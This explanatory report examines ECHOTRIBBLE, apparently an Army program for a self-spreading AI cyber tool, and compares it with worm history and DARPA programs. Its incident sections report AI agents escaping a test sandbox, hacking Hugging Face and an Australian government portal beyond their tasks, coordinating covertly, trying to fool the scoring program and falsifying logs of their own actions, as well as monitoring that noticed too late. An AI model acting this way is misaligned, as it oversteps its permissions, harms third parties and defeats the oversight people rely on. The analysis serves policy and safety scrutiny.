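AI companies are less likely than before to set their own limits on military use of their models. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. The Pentagon later took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If ECHOTRIBBLE's supplier accepts the Pentagon's terms, the law will set the outer limit on how the system can be used.

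### Legal review, approval and the law of war

The Army's lawyers review new weapons under Army Regulation 27-53. A 2017 law assumes that the armed services also review cyber capabilities meant as weapons. It requires the Defense Department to send the combined results to the congressional defense committees every quarter and to report the use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours. The public would not normally see these reports, but a few members of Congress should learn if the Army uses ECHOTRIBBLE as a weapon.

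Legal review of a weapon is simplest when the weapon does not change afterwards. The Army asked for a modular tool whose parts operators could swap, and an AI model inside it might behave differently on each network. If the software wrote a new version of itself for an unfamiliar device, no lawyer would have seen that version. Lawyers could instead review the limits set for all versions, but they would then need good evidence that every version stayed within them.

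Offensive cyber operations also need approval from senior officials. In 2018, Trump signed a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, on how the government approves them. The Pentagon's top lawyer said in 2020 that the memorandum lets the president delegate defined powers to the defense secretary for urgent military operations. The president therefore does not have to approve each operation. Because the text is secret, the public cannot tell how precisely a request for approval must describe the route, or whether the rules changed in 2026. Approval to attack one air base might not cover a copy of the software that reached a computer in a neutral country.

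In an armed conflict, the law of war applies to cyberattacks as well as to bombs. The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The fuel server is probably a lawful target because it keeps military aircraft flying. If it also schedules the town's heating oil deliveries, the commander has to weigh the harm of interrupting them against the value of grounding the aircraft. Six hours without deliveries may be tolerable, but deleting the server's programs could stop them for weeks, which would be much harder to justify.

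Distinction is harder to apply to the software's route. Lawyers disagree about how much harm a cyber operation must do to count as an attack, but quietly passing through a civilian computer usually would not count as one. Distinction therefore may not stop the software from traveling through a water utility. But if the software is likely to damage machines on the way, the commander has to take the expected harm to civilians into account.

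That calculation requires evidence from tests of how the software behaves. If the software had crashed 3 of the 200 machines it passed through in tests, a commander who expected it to cross 40 civilian machines could expect 0.6 crashes on average. The estimate would be rough, because real machines differ from test machines and a crash at a water utility is worse than one on an office printer.

The rules thus cover software that picks its own route, but only by governing the people who send it. A commander's estimate is much weaker if the commander knows neither the route nor the machines along it, though supporters of the program can fairly point out that commanders have always acted on estimates.

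Officials' promises that humans remain responsible do not solve this problem, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody was able to stop. The official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Investigators would want to know what the commander could have foreseen, but if the software had erased its traces, they might have only the original triggers and the test results as evidence.

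## Whether such software could be kept to its target

Even with a lawful target and a careful commander, software that spreads by itself can reach the wrong systems, make too many copies or fail to delete itself. Earlier worms had all these problems without AI. In 2026, AI agents also broke into, or tried to break into, systems that nobody had told them to attack.

### Making too many copies

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. He did not write it to destroy anything, but by a common but rough estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

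Morris had tried to limit the copying. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and usually left if the computer replied yes. But administrators could have kept it out by making their computers always reply yes, so Morris programmed the worm to install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check. A computer that replied yes 70 times would get about ten extra copies competing for its processor, and many machines became too slow to use.

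Morris had also expected restarts to clear the copies. Administrators typically restarted a computer every week or two, but new copies arrived much faster. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but it had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. The appeals court that upheld his conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

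The number of copies caused all this damage. ECHOTRIBBLE could do the same kind of harm even if it never disabled the wrong machine, and its copies might be much larger. Forty copies, each carrying a 3.5-gigabyte language model, would take up 140 gigabytes.

It would also be harder to predict how often an AI agent would copy itself. Anyone with Morris's code and a good estimate of the traffic could have worked out the effect of the one-in-seven rule. If an agent decides for itself whether another copy would help, there is no fixed number to put into the calculation.

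Agents can overload a system even without copying themselves. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic from agents that OpenAI was testing knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in.

### Reaching the wrong systems

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was very good at recognizing its target. USB sticks could carry it to isolated equipment, but its destructive code ran only if it found particular Siemens controllers connected to at least 33 motor drives from two specific manufacturers, running at speeds that suited centrifuges.

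Stuxnet's spread was much less precise. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 40,000 of them outside Iran. The worm also got into the network of the American oil company Chevron, which reported no damage. Its makers had limited each infected USB stick to infecting three computers, but this did not limit the total, because each of those computers could infect new sticks and the worm could also spread over local networks.

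NotPetya did far more harm to bystanders. According to the US and British governments, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017. It spread automatically through the networks it reached and made the data on their computers unusable. It reached other countries through the internal networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

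NotPetya is weak evidence of how a more careful military's software would behave, because its makers may not have cared about bystanders. But an obvious safeguard, a rule to stay inside the victim's network, would not have kept the worm in Ukraine, because Maersk's network there was connected to its offices around the world.

An AI agent might avoid some of these mistakes. It could read the files on an unfamiliar server, realize that the server belonged to a shipping company and leave it alone. But an agent might also find a reason to treat the shipping company as part of the target, whereas Stuxnet's fixed check gave the same result every time. Even perfect recognition of the target would not protect the machines that the agent passed through to reach it, such as those of the water utility in Anderson's example.

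### Failing to delete itself

Stuxnet was set to stop working after 24 June 2012. But that was two years after security researchers had discovered the worm, and the cutoff depended on each computer's clock being right. Stopping a program also does not necessarily remove its files.

The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to remove itself, which is more demanding. If it has made 10,000 copies and each deletes itself with 99.9% reliability, about ten will remain. The chance that none remain is about 1 in 22,000. For a 95% chance of leaving nothing behind, no more than about 1 in 195,000 copies could fail on average.

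The same software would be much more likely to leave no copies behind if it made fewer of them. With 40 copies and a cleanup that is 99.9% reliable for each, there is a 96% chance that none remain. Limiting copying is therefore also one of the best ways to make the cleanup work.

These figures assume that each copy succeeds or fails independently, which is probably too optimistic. If 2% of the 10,000 computers were switched off at the time set for deletion, 200 copies would miss it. They could delete themselves when the computers next started, but only if the programmers had planned for this. An owner who restored a nightly backup might also bring the program back weeks later.

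In the Army's slides, one copy makes three more. If the ten leftover copies could still do that, and every new copy did the same, there would be 10,930 copies after six rounds. Leftovers that could no longer spread would be less dangerous, though an adversary could still take them apart and reuse the techniques. NotPetya spread partly by using a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

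### The 2026 incidents

Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's article lists four incidents. In three of them, nobody seems to have told the agents to attack anything. In the fourth and most serious, OpenAI had told the agents to hack test software, and they went on to break into a real company, Hugging Face. This is the closest parallel to ECHOTRIBBLE, which would also be an agent assigned a target to attack.

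#### Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment meant to be isolated, with some safeguards off. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

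Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks, which supports Krueger's claim that AI systems have "knowingly" attacked the wrong systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

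OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent took part. But more than half of the 1,200 on the message board did. If ECHOTRIBBLE's copies could exchange messages, a bad idea might spread from one copy to the others in the same way.

#### The Australian government

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had found no evidence that personal information was accessed but was still investigating.

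#### The US Education Department

On 17 June, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to one of the Education Department's websites, including a crude, failed attempt to get past the site's filters. As far as anyone has found, they did not get into any non-public part of the department's systems. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, think the agents were trying to answer a test question about school counselors and harassment.

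More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI. Education Week's headline, *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), also attributes the activity to the company's models. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

#### RubyGems

RubyGems is a site where programmers share packages of code. In May, attackers published more than 2,000 packages there, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). The maintainers suspended new registrations.

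Researchers later concluded that OpenAI agents were very likely responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds their most convincing evidence in the similarity to OpenAI agents' earlier use of abandoned wikis, which OpenAI had confirmed. Many of the RubyGems packages were collecting public documents from British government websites. Some also tried to steal access keys, but it is unclear whether they succeeded. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reports that OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September. The evidence of who was responsible is therefore weaker here than in the Australian case.

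#### Shortcuts

In the last three cases, the agents appear to have been given ordinary research tasks and to have hacked as a shortcut. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, warned about such shortcuts in August after a much smaller incident. An AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent told to keep a server offline until morning might similarly shut down the whole building's power because that was easier.

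The incidents give little indication of how often this happens. They all involve, or probably involve, one company's agents. OpenAI found the Australian break-in while reviewing "billions" of agent runs, so such cases may be very rare. But an agent built to attack would have many more chances to attack the wrong target than one that looks up medical spending.

### What the Army could do differently

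A military tool need not behave like these agents. OpenAI was testing what its models could do with safeguards off, and it reported that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The Army could also use the scaffolding Marcellino described to narrow the AI's job, so that a model suggests the route but fixed code decides whether to allow each copy and each attack.

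| Safeguard | How it would work | Needs contact with operators? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target check | Code blocks the attack unless the machine matches a detailed description | No | The description may be out of date, and the check does not protect machines on the route |
| Network boundary | Code blocks movement outside a list of approved addresses | No | Somebody else may be using an approved address |
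| Copy limit | Each copy receives a fixed number of permits to make more | No | A restored backup could duplicate the permits |
| Expiry date | Every copy stops and deletes itself at a set time | No | Clocks can be wrong, and machines can be switched off |
| Stop order | Operators tell all the copies to quit | Yes | Some copies may be out of reach, and defenders might imitate the order |
| Test on a closed network | The Army counts wrong machines touched and copies left behind | No | Real networks contain machines that the testers did not expect |

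A well-designed copy limit could solve the problem that Stuxnet's limit of three left unsolved. Suppose the first copy starts with 12 permits. It uses one to make a new copy, gives that copy five, and keeps the other six. However the copies divide the permits after that, they cannot make more than 12 new copies in total. They do not need to contact each other or the Army, so the limit would also work on an air-gapped network.

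Giving bystanders a way to keep the software out is harder. Defenders found in 2017 that NotPetya would not run on a computer that contained a file with a certain name, so they created the file. The Army could design its software to avoid computers with a similar marker and give the marker to hospitals, but an enemy who learned of it could put it on a missile server. Robert Morris faced the same problem with his 1988 worm, which checked whether a computer was already infected. Defenders could fake that signal, so he made the worm sometimes ignore it and install itself anyway.

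Testing would help most with small missions. If the software passed through 1,000 test machines without harming any it wasn't meant to, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a mission through 40 similar machines would wrongly harm 0.12 of them on average, while one through 10,000 would wrongly harm 30. The software would also have to stay inside the closed network. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

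The Army would also have to test what the software does when its task is impossible. For example, an enemy might have removed the target server before the software arrived. An agent trained to keep trying could then start attacking other machines for clues, much as OpenAI's agents did. An agent trained to give up easily would be safer but would fail more missions.

### Why stealth makes errors harder to stop

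OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attacks even though they ran on its own computers. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about earlier activity in the ExploitGym tests, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After the outage on 4 July, the company found that agents had taken over the internal service. It added restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents found another way out the next day. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes real-time or near-real-time monitoring as critical to preventing another breach.

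The Australian case took much longer. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email then went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that if such a well-resourced lab could not see what its agent was doing, other organizations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

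ECHOTRIBBLE's operators would get only sparse reports from other people's computers, so they would see much less than OpenAI could. If the software reported once a day and each new copy made three more after six hours, it could be on 121 machines by the time the first report arrived. A short report might not show that most of those were the wrong machines.

The reports might also be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they believed the scoring program would check those records. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Separate code could keep a more reliable record for the Army, but the need for stealth would limit the record's detail.

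Bystanders would have trouble helping. If a copy reached a hospital by mistake, its technicians would be well placed to notice a fault, but the software would be hiding from them and they would not know whom to call. The Army might have to reveal a secret operation to warn the hospital, whereas OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents the day after detecting the suspicious activity.

The Army could ask for software that hides only on the adversary's machines and identifies itself everywhere else, but the software would first have to determine whose machine it was on. A copy that misidentified a hospital's machine as the adversary's would keep hiding there.

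## How the program differs from DARPA's cyber research

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, has no known part in ECHOTRIBBLE. In 2017, it publicly asked for autonomous agents that would break into other people's networks and neutralize software there, and it published more about that project than the Army has about ECHOTRIBBLE. Pearl inferred from the public papers that ECHOTRIBBLE was not "some top-secret DARPA initiative", but this wording could give the mistaken impression that DARPA does this kind of work in secret while the Army does it in the open.

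### How DARPA usually works

The US government created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to pursue military technologies that the armed services might think too risky or too far off. The agency has no large laboratories of its own. A program manager picks a problem, pays companies and universities to work on it for a few years, and then looks for a military organization to adopt the result.

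Many of these programs start with a public call for proposals. DARPA (2024) named eight of its cyber programs in a briefing for potential bidders, most of them about making software safer or easier to repair. DARPA's leaders also talk to the press about offense and defense. Janes (2020) reported that Peter Highnam, then acting director, told reporters that the speed of cyber operations had "demanded" the use of AI. ARCYBER's commander made much the same argument six years later.

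DARPA still has a reputation for secrecy. SecurityWeek's *DARPA Launches ‘Plan X’ to Sharpen Cyber Weapons* called the agency "secretive," although DARPA itself had announced the program.

DARPA and the Army can each issue a public call without making the later work public. CFIC's pages show what ARCYBER asked for and how many companies answered, but the Army could still keep the finished code, the test results and any use of the software secret.

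### Plan X and the two contests

DARPA announced Plan X in May 2012, according to *DARPA's Plan X Uses New Technologies to 'See' Cyber Effects* (Pellerin, 2014). Nextgov's *Pentagon to bolster networks and cyberattack capabilities with 'Plan X'* (2012) described tools that would "lay the foundation for launching malware" against foreign networks. DARPA's *What is the Plan X program?* describes software for planning, conducting and assessing cyber operations, and rules out developing "cyber offensive technologies or effects". The two accounts are compatible if Plan X provided the software for managing operations and others supplied the offensive tools.

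Plan X's program manager, Frank Pound, explained its design in the Department of War's *DARPA’s Plan X Gives Military Operators a Place to Wage Cyber Warfare*. His engineers turned hacking and monitoring tools into apps, so that planners could choose an effect without learning each tool's commands. Pound said it was not practical to teach every tool to 6,000 new Cyber Command personnel. Planners could also build a course of action by stacking blocks on a screen, with conditions such as "if this happens, then do this". Operators were to use Plan X outside the laboratory for the first time in two military exercises in 2016, and DARPA planned to hand it to Cyber Command the following year.

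DARPA's Plan X fits the usual meaning of "C2 framework" more closely than ECHOTRIBBLE does, because it gave people a better console. The Army now wants software that requires much less of its operator.

DARPA also tested full automation in public contests. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computers working without human help found flaws in specially written programs, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. A system called Mayhem won $2 million, then came last in a contest against 14 human teams.

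In 2016, machines could attack and defend by themselves, but only in an artificial environment, and skilled people were still better. DARPA then set out to combine people and machines. Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Merge Human and Computer Cyber Defenders* (2018) describes a program called CHESS, in which human experts would handle the abstract problems that computers found difficult.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, returned to full automation but dropped the attacks on rivals. The teams' AI systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that the organizers banned human interaction in the final and also scored systems on proving that a flaw was real.

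In the 2024 semifinal, the systems together found 22 of the flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found a real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database program. In the final, the seven remaining systems found 77% of the planted flaws and repaired 61%, according to Daily Security Review's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. Team Atlanta, which included engineers from Georgia Tech and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize. DARPA has released all seven systems as open source.

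DARPA's contest is a poor precedent for ECHOTRIBBLE's purpose because its systems looked for flaws to repair. An agent that has to break into each new device might use the same skill to get in.

### HACCS

The closest public precedent is DARPA's Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS), which targeted botnets. A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over and controls together. It might include a home security camera helping to flood a website with traffic.

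DARPA's 2017 call for proposals, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)*, divides the work among four groups of contractors. The first would find infected networks and identify the devices and software on them. The second would write code to break in through publicly known flaws. The third would build agents that moved through the network to the infected device and neutralized the botnet software. The fourth would combine everything into one system and test it.

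DARPA wanted software agents that could enter an infected device, such as a security camera, remove or block the botnet software, and leave, even if the owner didn't know about the infection and wasn't taking part. By the end of the program, DARPA wanted the system to have characterized 80% of the world's internet addresses and to have 1,000 ways to break into devices.

*Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, the program manager's briefing for bidders (Keromytis, 2017), cites Welchia as one earlier example of an approach that was feasible but "unreliable and unsafe". Welchia was a 2003 worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It produced so much traffic while looking for more computers that it disrupted networks. DARPA wanted software that could do this kind of cleanup without causing such damage.

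DARPA scheduled four years of work, starting in April 2018. The program's web page, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, lists it as complete but gives no results. The page is therefore evidence of what DARPA wanted, but not that the agents met their targets or that anyone used them.

### HACCS and ECHOTRIBBLE compared

DARPA wanted agents that would "autonomously navigate" networks and neutralize what they found, and the Army used almost the same words in its request. The shared wording may be ordinary military vocabulary, and no source reports a connection between the programs.

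The Army's program is better read as mainly a way to attack adversaries' computer systems, which is how Biddle understood it. But the Army may also have had in mind a job like the one in HACCS, removing botnet software from infected devices. That job would fit the Army's odd phrase "deleting the threat from the target", with the infected device as the target and the botnet software as the threat. The Army might even count it as offense, because it means breaking into a stranger's computer.

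#### Permitted effects

DARPA wanted to stop the botnet software "without affecting the systems and networks" it ran on. If side effects were unavoidable, contractors had to measure them. One bidder asked whether an agent could cut off a network's other communications, and Keromytis replied that DARPA preferred to minimize such effects.

The quoted ECHOTRIBBLE requirements set no comparable limit on damage to the rest of a machine; "safe, rule-bound propagation" concerns how the software spreads. If both tools reached a factory's computer, HACCS would be expected to leave the factory running, while the purpose of an ECHOTRIBBLE mission might be to shut it down.

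DARPA said stealth was not a priority for HACCS, while the Army asked for covert signals and several ways to avoid detection. HACCS agents could stay on a device only for a limited time and had to shut down cleanly if they found no botnet.

HACCS still carried risks, because it was meant to operate on bystanders' computers. When asked whether these could include computers in the electrical grid and factories, Keromytis said yes, and that the agents' rules would determine whether and how to act there. Hyrum Anderson's worry about software passing through a US water utility would also have applied to HACCS. Unlike the Army, DARPA named the problem in public and told bidders to deal with it.

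#### Safety evidence

DARPA set targets for the agents in each of three 16-month phases:

| Phase | Simulated network layouts | Share of agent code verified | Rules the agents must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | No target |
| 2 | 1,000 | 75% | Written in a precise mathematical form |
| 3 | 10,000 | 95% | Mathematically verified |

The last column refers to formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program obeys a stated rule. If its assumptions are true, a proof can show that an agent would stay out of a forbidden network every time, whereas a test can only show that it did so in, for example, 1,000 trials.

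DARPA's final target for detecting botnets and identifying devices was 95% accuracy. If 5% of 10,000 networks were misidentified, agents would have wrong information about 500 of them. An agent that mistook a hospital for an office could enter it despite a perfectly verified rule against entering hospitals. DARPA anticipated part of this problem by asking for break-in methods that would be safe even on a wrongly identified device.

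DARPA also planned for the Air Force Research Laboratory to help independently validate the contractors' results. The quoted passages from the ECHOTRIBBLE papers don't specify a share of code to verify, a number of test networks or an outside check, though the statement of work could add all three.

The Army would find it hard to copy DARPA's standard if the software used a language model, which has no short list of written rules to check. A contractor could still prove that the scaffolding around the model blocked any move outside the approved addresses. HACCS is a useful precedent because DARPA treated such limits as part of the product.

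#### Intended user

DARPA did not plan to operate HACCS. Keromytis said the technology would go to "operational partners with the appropriate legal authorities". When a bidder asked whether the program implied a need for authority to carry out offensive operations, he answered that doctrine and law were outside the program's technical scope.

ARCYBER is both the sponsor of ECHOTRIBBLE and its likely user. This should make it easier to build something that soldiers need, but it removes a step at which a separate organization would decide whether to accept the technology. The Army might benefit from DARPA's work, because HACCS contractors had to deliver their source code and DARPA wanted the government to have the right to reuse it.

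### From a research program to a purchase

HACCS and the AI Cyber Challenge are examples of two common ways DARPA pays for research. ECHOTRIBBLE is closer to an ordinary purchase, although its contract may be unusual.

| | HACCS | AI Cyber Challenge | ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | DARPA | DARPA, with the health research agency ARPA-H | ARCYBER |
| Stage | Research into whether safe agents were feasible | Contest between experimental systems | Search for a supplier of a prototype |
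| Route to payment | Procurement contracts under federal purchasing rules | Prizes | Bids through CFIC, then a contract on terms not yet public |
| Planned time | Four years, with a demonstration in a military exercise in the last phase | Two years | About six months to a prototype |
| Disclosure | Full call for proposals, questions and answers, several contractors and prices | Winners, scores and the finalists' code | Event papers and the number of bids, but not the company or price |

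The programs differ most in their schedules. The Army's is six months, by which point HACCS contractors would have been less than halfway through a first phase that ended with agents moving through ten simulated layouts. The Army's shorter schedule may be reasonable, because AI agents are far more capable than in 2018 and a supplier may already have much of the software. But experimenting on a real network is still unsafe, and six months leaves little time for the kind of evidence that DARPA expected to spend four years gathering.

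DARPA also disclosed more at the contract stage. *DARPA hires two trusted computing companies to devise cyber security* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2018) named the first two HACCS contractors, Sotera Defense Solutions and Aarno Labs, about six months after proposals were due. The same publication's *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project* reported another contract, worth $7.9 million. ExecutiveBiz reported two more, for $8.7 million and $7.5 million, and said DARPA had received 30 offers.

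ECHOTRIBBLE had no announced contract when Stanciuc wrote about it, so the Army may yet name its supplier.

### Classified work

HACCS also had limits on disclosure. DARPA kept the program's total budget private and could require contractors to get permission before publishing their results. Technical development was unclassified, but the contractors who would combine and test the system needed some staff with Top Secret clearances.

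Some military research is classified from the start, and DARPA's may include agents much like ECHOTRIBBLE's. Those programs could have stricter or looser safety requirements than the Army's request, and they might already have produced a working tool. Readers can use public documents to compare ECHOTRIBBLE with HACCS, but not with a secret DARPA program. ECHOTRIBBLE could itself become classified, since the Army doesn't have to reveal what it receives in response to a public request.
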